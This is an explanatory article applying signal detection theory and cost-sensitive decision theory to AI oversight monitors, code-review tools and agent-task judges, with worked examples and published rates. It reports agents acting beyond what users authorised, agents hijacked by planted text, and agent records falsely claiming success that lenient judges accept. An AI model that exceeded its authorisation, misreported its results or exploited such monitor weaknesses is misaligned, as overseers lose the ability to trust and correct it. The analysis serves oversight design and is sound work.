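# How an Oversight Model's Training Objective Sets Its Detection Threshold

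## What an oversight model does, and why its threshold differs from its ability

An oversight model, or monitor, is an AI model that checks the outputs or actions of another AI system and flags those that appear wrong or unsafe. Companies use monitors because AI systems now write code and operate computers faster than people can check their work. A flag either blocks the item or sends it to a human reviewer for a decision.

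Every monitor passes some bad items and flags some harmless ones. The balance between these errors depends on the monitor's detection threshold, which is how much evidence it needs before it flags an item. The threshold depends in turn on the monitor's instructions and on its training objective, the quantity that training pushes the model to maximise. Two monitors with different thresholds can flag very different numbers of items even if they are equally good at telling bad items from harmless ones.

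### From item to flag to reviewer

Code review is the most familiar use. OpenAI runs a monitor that reads proposed code changes and comments on suspected bugs. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). Each change's author receives the comments and acts as the reviewer. The monitor commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding system, and 46% of those comments led the author to alter the code.

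Other monitors watch agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as running commands on a user's machine. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the agent works inside a sandbox with restricted permissions. To act outside it, the agent files a request, which a separate model approves or denies with a reason. After a denial, the agent must find a safer route or ask the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this process with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the monitor, which denies 7. The agent finds another way in 4 of those 7 cases, so the user has to look at 3 actions.

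Anthropic has a similar monitor in its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several of its plans would use the monitor by default from August 14, 2026. Claude Code falls back to manual approval after the monitor blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

A third use is judging whether an agent finished its task. The judge reads a record of screenshots and actions and decides whether the run succeeded. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers need these verdicts to score agents, to select training data and to train agents by rewarding successful runs (reinforcement learning). Human annotators cannot keep up with the volume. A wrong verdict can enter a score or a training run without any reviewer seeing it.

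### Four outcomes and four rates

An item is either bad or benign, and the monitor either flags it or passes it, which gives four outcomes. Flagging a bad item is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a benign item is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection.

Four rates describe how often these happen:

- **Recall** is the share of bad items that the monitor flags.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of benign items that it flags.
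- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are in fact bad.
- **The base rate** is the share of all items that are bad, whatever the monitor does.

Recall is the fraction of actual problems that a monitor flags, and precision is the fraction of its flags that are actual problems. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall, but its precision equals the base rate of problems.

A hypothetical monitor reads 10,000 items a day at a base rate of 1%, so 100 items are bad and 9,900 are benign. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of its performance, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be correct on 99% of the items and catch none of the bad ones.

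### Two curves and a line

Signal detection theory separates how well a detector can tell two kinds of item apart from how readily it raises an alarm. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy traces the theory to work published in 1954 that grew out of statistical decision theory. It has since spread to medical diagnosis, baggage screening and memory research. It helps explain why different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which a president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out in 1949. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) write in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that this was partly because some radiologists needed less evidence than others before they reported a problem.

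Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed signal detection theory as a framework for people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy or unfairness. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats human monitoring of AI as a signal detection task. The same analysis works when the checker is a model.

Suppose the monitor gives each item a single score for how strong the evidence is that the item is bad. Most benign items score low, but a legitimate command to delete old files may score high. If we plot how often each score occurs, the benign items form a bell curve, and the bad items form a second bell curve further to the right because they score higher on average. The two curves overlap because some bad items look routine.

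The monitor must set a threshold on this scale and flag whatever falls to the right of it. Recall is the share of the bad curve to the right of the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of the benign curve to the right of it. Moving the threshold therefore raises or lowers both rates together. Recall can rise while the false-positive rate falls only if the curves overlap less.

Two numbers describe this picture. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between those centres. A positive c means that the monitor is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means that it flags readily. With H for recall and F for the false-positive rate:

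d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z is the inverse of the normal distribution. It converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.933) is about 1.5 and z(0.067) is about −1.5. The line lies −z(F) standard deviations above the benign centre and z(H) below the bad centre, and these distances add up to d′. Subtracting half of d′ from the first distance gives c.

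Let the example monitor have a d′ of 3, which is good discrimination. The table shows its day with the line in two places.

| Example monitor (illustration) | Line at the midpoint, 1.5 above the benign centre | Line at 2.67 above the benign centre |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion c | 0 | 1.17 |
| Recall | 93% | 63% |
| False-positive rate | 6.7% | 0.38% |
| Bad items caught, of 100 | 93 | 63 |
| False alarms, of 9,900 | about 661 | about 38 |
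| Precision | 12% | 62% |

With the threshold at the midpoint, reviewers would open about 754 items a day and find that seven out of eight are harmless. With the stricter threshold, they would open about 101, most of them bad, but 30 more bad items would go unseen. The monitor's ability is the same at both settings, since z(0.933) − z(0.067) and z(0.63) − z(0.0038) both come to 3. Which setting is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

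The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's recall on the vertical axis against its false-positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible criterion. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. A monitor that does no better than chance follows the diagonal between those corners, and a better one bows further towards the top left. Discrimination determines which curve the monitor is on, and the criterion sets its operating point on that curve. A second invented monitor with a d′ of 4 could keep the same 38 false alarms a day and catch 91 bad items instead of 63.

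Percentage correct mixes ability with threshold. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people taking a memory test on faces, half of which they have seen before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also mistakes half of the new ones for old. They score 84% and 74% correct, even though both have a d′ of about 2. The scores differ because the second person says "old" more readily, with a c of about −1.

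### Why rare problems drag precision down

The 12% precision at the midpoint may look like the mark of a poor monitor. It comes almost entirely from the base rate. With b for the base rate:

precision = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

With its threshold at the midpoint, the example monitor has a precision of 93% when half of all items are bad, 12% when 1% are bad, and 1.4% when 0.1% are bad. Its recall and false-positive rate are the same in all three cases. Precision falls because benign items come to outnumber bad ones so heavily that wrongly flagging even a small fraction of them produces far more false alarms than true catches.

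Computer security has had this problem for decades. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a measurement at one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that base rate, the example monitor, with its threshold at the midpoint, would raise nearly 670 false alarms among 10,000 alerts containing a single attack. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate, and a test set in which half the items are bad will make almost any monitor look far more precise than it will be in use.

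### A yes-or-no monitor still has a threshold

Some monitors output a score, and an engineer picks the cutoff. Many others output only a yes-or-no verdict and have no explicit threshold in their code. But evidence comes in degrees, so these monitors still have an effective threshold, which is the strength of evidence at which their answer changes from "no" to "yes".

Both formulas need H and F, which are measured on a set of items whose true status is known. H is the fraction of bad items the monitor flags, and F is the fraction of benign items it flags. The set has to contain both kinds, because a monitor that flags everything also has perfect recall. In a small set, either rate can easily come out as exactly 0 or 1, where z is infinite, so a monitor that catches every bad item has no finite d′. A common remedy, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses for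 people checking AI-assisted work, is to add one half to the number of hits and one to the number of bad items, and likewise one half to the number of false alarms and one to the number of benign items.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured a shift in effective threshold by having five language models accept or reject an assistant's restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's stated requirements. The models were always given the evidence of any fault. The researchers varied only the assistant's account of how it had reached its choice, from no account to a detailed one that claimed to have double-checked everything. In the version where the customer reviews lacked restaurant names, false alarms (rejections of correct recommendations) rose from 39% to 60% as the account became more detailed. The criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while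 d′ went from 2.42 to 2.68. Accuracy dropped from 80% to 70%, which could easily be mistaken for a loss of ability. The steadiness of d′ is weaker evidence than the rise in false alarms, because the models caught every planted error when given the fuller accounts, and the value of d′ therefore depends partly on the correction for perfect scores.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a second example, a monitor in daily use. The monitor's first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. It flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 6.6% of a set of real overeager actions, in which the agent went beyond what its user had authorised. Those rates give a d′ of about 2.9 and a c close to zero. A second stage then reasons in writing about whatever the first flags. Together, the two stages have a false-positive rate of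 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, which give a d′ of about 3.6 and a c of about 0.85. The full system discriminates better than its first stage but misses more because its threshold for flagging is much higher. The miss rates come from only 52 cases, so the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

### Where the model of two equal curves fails

The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. A single pair of rates cannot test this, because the formulas use both rates to compute their two estimates, which leaves no data to check the fit. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal widths especially doubtful. Testing it requires graded answers, such as confidence ratings, which give several points on the ROC curve instead of one.

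In AI oversight, the curves for good and bad cases probably have unequal widths, because "bad" covers very different things. OpenAI's action monitor denied 99.3% of synthetic cases in which planted text had hijacked the agent, but 90.3% of those in which the agent was merely overeager. If the monitor applies the same threshold to both groups, their centres lie more than a standard deviation apart. Pooling them gives a wide and possibly lopsided curve.

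Unequal widths make d′ depend on where the line is. Suppose the example monitor's bad items were spread twice as widely as its benign ones, with the centres still 3 benign standard deviations apart. The formula would give a d′ of 2.25 with the line at 1.5 and 2.83 with the line at 2.67, so the monitor would seem to have improved when only its line had moved. Landy shows that a single line is not the best rule in such a case, because the wider curve also rises above the narrower one at the far low end of the scale.

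The simple form of the theory also assumes a fixed threshold, but language models can give different answers to the same prompt. One of the five models that Chen and colleagues tested changed its decision across three identical runs in 16.8% of cases, while two others did so in about 1%. This variation lowers the measured d′, and the verdicts alone are not enough to tell whether the evidence or the threshold varied.

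## How the costs in an objective become a threshold

In decision theory, the relative costs of misses and false alarms determine a cutoff probability, p*. Flagging an item is worthwhile if its probability of being bad is above p*. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives p* from the values assigned to the four possible outcomes, and the same derivation works for any objective that assigns values to hits, misses and false alarms.

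### From four payoffs to a cutoff probability

Let V(hit), V(miss), V(false alarm) and V(correct rejection) be what each outcome is worth, all in the same unit, such as minutes or dollars. If an item has a probability p of being bad, the two possible verdicts have these expected payoffs:

flag: p × V(hit) + (1 − p) × V(false alarm)

pass: p × V(miss) + (1 − p) × V(correct rejection)

Flagging pays when the first is at least as large as the second. Collecting the terms for bad items on one side and those for benign items on the other gives

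p × [V(hit) − V(miss)] ≥ (1 − p) × [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)]

The bracket on the left is the gain from a right verdict on a bad item, G_bad. The bracket on the right is the gain from a right verdict on a benign item, G_benign. Solving for p gives the cutoff:

p* = G_benign / (G_benign + G_bad)

If a right verdict is worth the same on bad and benign items, the threshold p* is 0.5. If it is worth nine times as much on a bad item, p* is 0.1, and the monitor should flag many items that are probably harmless.

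The payoffs can differ from item to item. In Elkan's credit-card example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. The formula gives a cutoff of about a 15% probability of fraud for a $100 payment and about 2% for a $10,000 payment. The bank should therefore refuse some large payments that are probably legitimate.

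### From a cutoff probability to a line on the evidence scale

A monitor sees evidence, and the probability that an item is bad depends on both the evidence and the base rate b. Bayes' rule connects them. Before any evidence, the odds that an item is bad are b to 1 − b. The evidence multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the bad curve divided by the height of the benign curve at the item's score. The probability exceeds p* when the likelihood ratio exceeds

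β = [(1 − b) / b] × [p* / (1 − p*)]

For two normal curves of equal width, Landy shows that this line lies at

c = (1/d′) × {ln[(1 − b) / b] + ln[p* / (1 − p*)]}

The base rate and the payoffs each add a separate term to the criterion, c. In the example monitor, where 1% of items are bad and d′ is 3, the base rate raises c by 1.53 and a p* of 0.25 lowers it by 0.37, to 1.17. This is the stricter of the two lines in the earlier table, with a recall of 63%.

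Dividing by d′ means the same costs move a weak monitor's threshold further than a strong one's. A monitor with a d′ of 2, the same base rate and the same p* of 0.25 should catch only 23% of bad items, because much of its evidence is too ambiguous to justify a flag at those costs.

### OpenAI's utility for a code-review finding

Trębacz and colleagues published the quantity that they want each finding of OpenAI's code-review monitor to maximise:

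P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is the cost that catching a real bug avoids, C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the damage that a wrong comment does. Since P(incorrect) is 1 − P(correct), a finding has positive value only if

P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

The right-hand side is p*. The general formula gives the same result if a hit is worth C_saved − C_verification, a false alarm is worth −C_verification − C_false alarm, and passing an item is worth zero.

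OpenAI gave no values for these costs, so this example uses invented ones, with C_saved at 10, C_false alarm at 2 and C_verification at 1. Then p* is 3/12, or 0.25, which puts the monitor at the stricter threshold again, with about 101 flags a day, a recall of 63% and a precision of 62%. Precision is well above p* because it is an average over all flagged items, while p* is the lowest probability at which an item is flagged.

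If the verification cost, C_verification, rises to 3, the cutoff rises to 5/12, or 0.42. The monitor then flags about 71 items, recall falls to 53% and precision rises to 75%. The monitor looks better to reviewers because they see the higher precision but not the ten additional bad items that pass each day.

Checking time raises the threshold more than damage from false alarms does, because reviewers also spend time checking correct findings. Adding 2 to C_false alarm instead would raise p* only to 0.36. If checking a comment costs as much as a real bug would, p* reaches 1 and the monitor should make no comments.

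OpenAI's formula sums only over the findings the monitor makes, so it has no term for missed bugs. This doesn't matter if C_saved includes the full damage the bug would have caused and the monitor maximises the total over all possible findings. Missing a bug then lowers the total by the amount that catching it would have saved. A penalty of 10 for every miss, with no credit for a catch, would give the same p* of 0.25.

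The best threshold changes if someone reads the formula as an average per flag instead of a total. With the original costs, the example monitor scores about 454 units a day, or 4.5 per flag. Raising its threshold to the stricter setting would cut the daily total to 427 but raise the average to 6.0. A team that tracked the average would keep raising the threshold until only the surest flags remained.

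Adding a penalty for misses on top of the credit for catches would err in the other direction, counting each bug twice and lowering p* from 0.25 to 0.14. Elkan warns that people easily make such errors when they measure costs from different starting points.

### Why OpenAI put precision first

Trębacz and colleagues chose to give up some recall for comments that developers would trust. They argue that people bypass a safety tool that is slow or noisy, even when it is technically sound. A noisy monitor with high measured recall may therefore catch less in practice than a stricter one. The example monitor's lenient setting produces 754 flags a day and 93 catches. If that many flags led half of the reviewers to ignore the monitor, the catches would fall to about 47, fewer than the 63 at the stricter setting. Trębacz and colleagues present the claim that people bypass noisy tools as a lesson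 from deployment, and they report no experiment that compared adoption at different settings.

A correct comment can also have negative value. The post's example is flagging a typo in a code comment in a personal research notebook, where C_saved is close to zero and the author still has to read the finding. Verification can be slow. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz described comments that looked wrong at first and took an hour of investigation to confirm. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade comments also found it hard to judge code they did not maintain.

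OpenAI describes its balance between precision and recall as an opinionated guess and lets developers change it through written guidelines. Developers can have the monitor report anything from only the most critical and certain problems to as many findings as possible, and its precision and recall change accordingly. Other changes improved both. GPT-5.1-Codex with access to the whole code repository had higher recall and precision than GPT-5, so its discrimination was better.

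The company also measured how often comments led to a code change. The rate was 53% for comments on human-written code and 46% for comments on code that Codex had written. Within OpenAI, it was 52.7%. More than 80% of people's reactions to comments were positive. These figures are an imperfect measure of precision, because a developer can ignore a correct comment for lack of time or change harmless code to satisfy a wrong one.

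Recall is harder to judge from the same post. OpenAI measured it on bugs that an earlier monitor had found and people had confirmed, so the measurement leaves out any bug that both overlooked. The post also mentions that fewer code changes needed a later bug fix, but gives no number.

### RevMate at Mozilla and Ubisoft

Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an LLM-based Review Assistant in Practice*, studied RevMate, a code-review assistant, at Mozilla and Ubisoft. RevMate used GPT-4o to suggest comments and a second model call to discard irrelevant ones. A human reviewer then chose whether to publish each remaining comment.

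Ubisoft's *Impact of an LLM-based Code Review Assistant in practice* (2025) reports the company's own results from six weeks in which 31 reviewers judged about 1,200 suggestions in 422 reviews. The reviewers published 7.2% of the suggestions and marked roughly another 20% as useful to the code's author or to the reviewer.

These rates show how large C_saved has to be. If reading a suggestion costs one unit and a wrong one does no further damage, a tool with 7.2% useful suggestions breaks even only when each useful one saves about 14 units. This break-even saving depends heavily on what counts as a correct finding, and it falls to 3.5 units if we count every suggestion that reviewers appreciated, which Ubisoft puts at 28.3%.

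Correctness and usefulness also diverged by type of comment. Ubisoft's reviewers published 18.6% of suggestions about restructuring code but only 5.2% of those about how the code functions. But among the suggestions they rejected, they marked 25% of the restructuring ones as incorrect, compared with 15.6% of the functional ones. Ubisoft suggests this is because the functional suggestions tended to be safe and obvious. Raising a monitor's confidence cutoff would filter out few such comments, because they have a high P(correct) and a low C_saved.

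Ubisoft has since put the assistant into production and made it available to authors before review, when the suggestions are more useful. Ubisoft's 7.2% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46% or 53% because Ubisoft's reviewers decided whether to publish a suggestion, while OpenAI's figures count code changes made after the monitor had commented.

### Review capacity as a price per flag

Many organisations don't assign a cost to each flag, but have a fixed number of people to check flags. *Partial VOROS* (2025), a proposal for scoring classifiers, requires that hits plus false alarms never exceed what the staff can handle. It gives the example of hospital alerts, where staff have limited time for patients however many alarms sound.

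When the number of reviews is capped, it is best to review the items most likely to be bad until the cap is reached. The last item reviewed sets the threshold. Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, proved that this gives the highest possible recall under the cap and that the resulting rule is a threshold on the likelihood ratio. They also proved that every cap has an equivalent set of class weights, under which an ordinary error-minimising classifier would use the same threshold. A cap on flags therefore changes the threshold in the same way as a larger penalty for each flag.

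Suppose the example monitor's reviewers can check 100 flags a day. With 10,000 items a day, this cap barely matters, because the monitor would raise only 101 flags at its original costs. If traffic grows to 100,000 items a day with the same base rate, 1,000 of them are bad, but reviewers can still check only 100 flags. The threshold has to rise until only the most blatant cases exceed it.

| Example monitor (illustration) | Checking costs 1, 10,000 items | Checking costs 3, 10,000 items | Cap of 100 flags, 100,000 items |
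|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff probability p* | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Line above the benign centre | 2.67 | 2.92 | 4.29 |
| Flags a day | 101 | 71 | 100 |
| Recall | 63% | 53% | 10% |
| Precision | 62% | 75% | 99% |
| Bad items missed a day | 37 | 47 | 901 |

With C_saved at 10 and C_false alarm at 2, the monitor would use a cutoff of 0.98 if checking a flag cost 9.7 units instead of 1. One more review a day would be worth the difference, 8.7 units, compared with only about 0.05 units at the original traffic. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) recommends deciding how much review capacity to buy in this way, by varying the budget, finding the best achievable performance at each level and working out the value of the next review.

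A better monitor would hardly help at the higher traffic, because even a perfect one could catch only 100 of the 1,000 bad items with 100 flags. Leaving the threshold unchanged would be worse, since the monitor would raise about 1,011 flags, and reviewers who checked 100 of them at random would find only 6% of the bad items.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which concerns monitors that read an AI agent's internal activity, instead limits the false-positive rate and sets the threshold to maximise recall within that limit. A limit of 0.38% would keep the example monitor's threshold at 2.67 and its recall at 63% regardless of traffic. If traffic grew tenfold, so would the number of flags, and somebody would have to pay for more reviewers.

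### A training-time grader has different costs

OpenAI also uses automated checks to grade code while training the models that write it. Trębacz and colleagues give these graders the opposite priority, which is to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept false alarms. The graders also receive extra information about the task, so they need to guess less about what the developer intended.

The cost formula explains most of this difference. Nobody reads a grader's flags one by one, so C_verification is close to zero. C_false alarm is also small, because rejecting a good answer wastes only a little training. If the example monitor had a C_verification of 0 and a C_false alarm of 0.5, p* would fall to 0.05. At the same 1% base rate, its recall would be 83% and its precision 29%. That many false alarms would exhaust a human reviewer but may be acceptable in a training run.

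*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for fearing misses more. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) considers a system that generates many answers and picks one that the grader accepts. Let q be the share of generated answers that are correct, and let m be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. If the grader never rejects a correct answer, the chance that the picked answer is correct approaches

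q / [q + (1 − q)m]

as the number of answers grows. With 30% correct answers and a grader that accepts a tenth of the wrong ones, the limit is 81%, and more answers cannot raise it. A grader that accepts no wrong answers but rejects half of the correct ones has a limit of 100%. It simply needs more answers to get there.

*OS-Themis* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a grader of computer-use agents. The grader rewards somewhat fewer successful runs so that it also rewards fewer failed ones, as long as it still rewards enough successes for the agent to learn from.

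The preference may be weaker in actual training than this reasoning suggests. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) corrupted a grader's verdicts on code. When the grader accepted half of the wrong solutions and rejected 5% of the correct ones, the trained model reached a peak test score of 0.878. With the two error rates swapped, it reached 0.896. Each setting had essentially one random seed, and swapping the rates also changes the grader's overall accuracy unless half of the solutions are correct. The paper concludes that its results do not establish a general preference for one kind of error.

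Trębacz and colleagues warn against using a single model for both jobs. A code-writing model trained against an over-sensitive grader may learn to produce overly cautious code that is harder to review.

### Where the costs enter

An objective that states no costs still implies some. The scikit-learn guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* notes that classifiers in this popular machine-learning library flag an item by default when its estimated probability of being positive exceeds 0.5, and that this cutoff is most likely wrong for a given task. The default treats a miss and a false alarm as equally costly. Developers can change this balance at several points.

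**Class weights** multiply the training loss on bad items. If each bad example counts w times as much as a benign one, a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 behaves as though its cutoff were 1/(1 + w). A weight of 3 gives the example monitor's p* of 0.25. Changing the mix of examples in the training set can have a similar effect, but Elkan found that it has little effect on some standard learning methods and recommends training on the data as they are, then applying p* to the resulting probabilities.

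**Reinforcement-learning rewards** set the payoffs directly. *SA-DRL* (Ferdous, Islam and Islam, 2026) trained two sets of detectors for ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files. One set had equal rewards and penalties of 1. The other lost 2 points for a miss and 0.5 for a false alarm. Across 480 training runs, the unequal penalties cut the average miss rate by 43%.

Rewards for right verdicts can change the threshold that the penalties alone would set. With penalties of 2 for a miss and 0.5 for a false alarm, and no rewards, p* is 0.2. If right verdicts also earn 1 point, the differences in score between a right and a wrong verdict become 3 and 1.5, and p* rises to 0.33. A developer who looked only at the 4:1 ratio of penalties would expect a lower threshold than the monitor actually has.

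**Human preference ratings** contain costs that nobody wrote down. Suppose a rater compares two reviews of the same code. The first lists three real bugs and a false one, and the second lists only two of the real bugs. A rater who prefers the second review gives a false comment a higher cost than missing the third bug. A model trained on many such choices learns an average of the raters' cost ratios, which is also affected by any bugs the raters failed to notice.

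Written instructions can change the costs after training. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues tested this in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), using descriptions of patients who might need emergency care. They asked each model for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. Comparing the probabilities with the recommendations shows which cost ratio best explains each model's decisions.

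They started with ChatGPT Health, a consumer service. In an earlier study, it had recognised only 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of other patients to hospital unnecessarily. The general-purpose models from other families in their main comparison caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false-positive rates of 12% to 28%. All the models ranked patients well, giving a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency at least 95% of the time.

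The researchers then told the models how many times worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary referral. A ratio of 5 implies a p* of 1/6, and a ratio of 10 implies 1/11. With these instructions, GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50% more emergencies than the service had. Other models also moved in the requested direction, but by different amounts. Two Claude models moved less than instructed, and GPT-5-mini without reasoning hardly moved.

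A change of threshold explains only part of ChatGPT Health's poor result. Moving along a fixed ROC curve would have increased unnecessary referrals, but GPT-5-mini's unnecessary referrals did not increase. Even at the service's own false-positive rate, the model's probabilities should have been good enough to catch more emergencies. The researchers could not examine the service's hidden instructions or reproduce its exact configuration.

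### When the derivation fails

The formula for p* assumes that the monitor's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that items with a stated probability of 25% turn out to be bad about 25% of the time. Suppose the example monitor overstates the odds that an item is bad by a factor of three. A cutoff of 0.25 on its stated probabilities would then flag every item whose true probability of being bad is above 0.10. The monitor would raise about 182 flags a day instead of 101, and precision would drop from 62% to 42%, even though its developers had set the cutoff to the intended p*.

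Current language models can be badly calibrated. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to pick the correct legal holding from a list, or to abstain if none was correct. When no option was correct, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Requiring at least 90% confidence removed many of these errors, but finding a cutoff that works takes examples with known answers.

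Elkan describes a similar repair for older classifiers whose probabilities are too extreme but whose ranking is usually right. Developers can test different cutoffs on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest cost. This works as long as a monitor's ranking is correct, because some cutoff on its distorted scale will match the desired p*.

Further training can undo the match. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) concerns models that predict the outcomes of actions. Bradley-Terry training, a common way to learn from preferences, uses only the difference between two options' scores. The paper tests decisions with the threshold from before this training and with one re-tuned afterwards, which shows how much of the damage a new threshold can repair. It measures the loss from a wrong decision by how far the true probability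 is from the threshold. For the example monitor, passing an item with a 30% chance of being bad loses only 0.6 units more on average than flagging it, while passing one with a 90% chance loses 7.8 more.

Models may also fail to act on their own probabilities. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave six small models the same evidence with different error costs. In one case, unnecessary help for a struggling student cost 100 and failing to prevent a dropout cost 1,000, so the model should have intervened at any dropout probability above 9%. The models often chose an action that contradicted the probability they had just stated, and their probabilities shifted when only the costs changed. Training them on the correct calculation reduced both problems, including on subjects and wordings absent from the training.

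p* is the threshold a model would reach if training fully maximised the objective. Real training stops earlier, so the model's threshold may end up somewhere between its starting value and p*. The model may also respond to new rewards by answering more or less often without getting better at telling which cases it should answer. *Omni-Persona* (2026) varied the rewards of a small model that had to answer some questions and decline others. Unequal rewards alone did not resolve the trade-off between the two, and the model's accuracy across both kinds of question stayed below its level before training. Developers therefore have to measure the threshold their monitor applies, because it may differ from the one they calculate from their costs.

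## Measured cases: what training and instructions changed in AI judges

To find out what moved a monitor's threshold, we need its recall and false-positive rate before and after a change. Several groups published such figures for language models in 2026. OpenAI had already met the trade-off between missed bugs and false claims with CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that after reinforcement learning on human ratings, CriticGPT was more conservative than ChatGPT, with higher precision and lower recall. The team could then catch more bugs by making a search over candidate critiques favour longer ones, but this also produced more false claims.

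### OSReward and the lenient judges

Sun and colleagues built the OSReward benchmark to test AI judges that decide whether an agent completed a computer task. It holds 1,019 runs on the web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, some of them 100 steps long. Three annotators labelled each run independently. All three agreed on 75% of the runs, and two senior reviewers settled or discarded the others. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures.

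The researchers gave the same prompt to 27 judge models that read both images and text. Each received the task, the agent's written thoughts and actions, and the last five screenshots, then answered "success" or "fail". The prompt included a warning that the agent's record might wrongly claim success, but it set no penalty for either kind of error.

If we count a failed run as a bad item and a "fail" verdict as a flag, 23 of the 27 judges have a positive c, meaning they are biased against flagging. Across all the judges, they accepted three failed runs for every successful run they rejected. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one.

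Two judges of almost equal ability can have criteria on opposite sides of the midpoint. GPT-5.2 caught 92% of failed runs but rejected 27% of successful ones. Qwen3.5-35B, an open model from Alibaba, caught 75% and rejected 8%. Their d′ values are 2.03 and 2.09, while their criteria (c) are −0.40 and 0.39. Their accuracies, 84% and 82%, don't show this difference. Qwen3.5-397B, which has eleven times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-35B, discriminates better, with a d′ of 2.46, but is still lenient, with a c of 0.44.

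The leniency seems to come from the judges' reliance on the agent's own words. When the researchers removed the text of the agent's thoughts and actions, 22.7% of verdicts flipped, compared with 5% to 7% when they changed which screenshots the judge saw. A judge can therefore easily accept a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success. Majority voting among the three best judges added only about one percentage point of accuracy, because the judges tend to err on the same runs.

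### What training did to two of the judges

To build a cheap judge without this leniency, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B in two stages and named the results OS-Shepherd.

The models first learned, through supervised fine-tuning, to reproduce verdicts and written reasoning on about 96,600 examples, 41% of which were failures. The verdicts came from several strong AI judges, and the researchers kept only the runs on which almost all of the judges agreed.

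The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs. Most were failures that looked like successes. For these, the model's usual verdict was wrong, but some of its randomly sampled verdicts were right. The researchers also included some ordinary successful runs. A correct verdict earned 1 point, a wrong one earned 0.1, and an answer in the wrong format earned nothing.

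The table gives the published rates on the full benchmark before and after both stages, with d′ and c calculated from them.

| | 35B before | 35B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (failed runs rejected) | 74.5% | 86.2% | 59.9% | 86.0% |
| False-positive rate (successful runs rejected) | 7.6% | 15.0% | 1.1% | 13.4% |
| Accuracy | 82.2% | 85.6% | 76.7% | 86.1% |
| d′ | 2.09 | 2.13 | 2.54 | 2.19 |
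| c | 0.39 | −0.03 | 1.02 | 0.01 |

The 35B model discriminates about as well after training as before. Training moved its detection threshold from a level that favored not flagging to the midpoint, and that shift accounts for nearly all of its gain in accuracy.

The 9B model gained more than nine points of accuracy without any rise in d′. It caught about 151 more failed runs and wrongly rejected about 54 more successful ones. This raised accuracy only because failures are common in the benchmark. If 1% of the runs were failures, as in the example monitor's traffic, the same changes in the rates of caught failures and wrongly rejected successes would cut accuracy from 98.5% to 86.6%.

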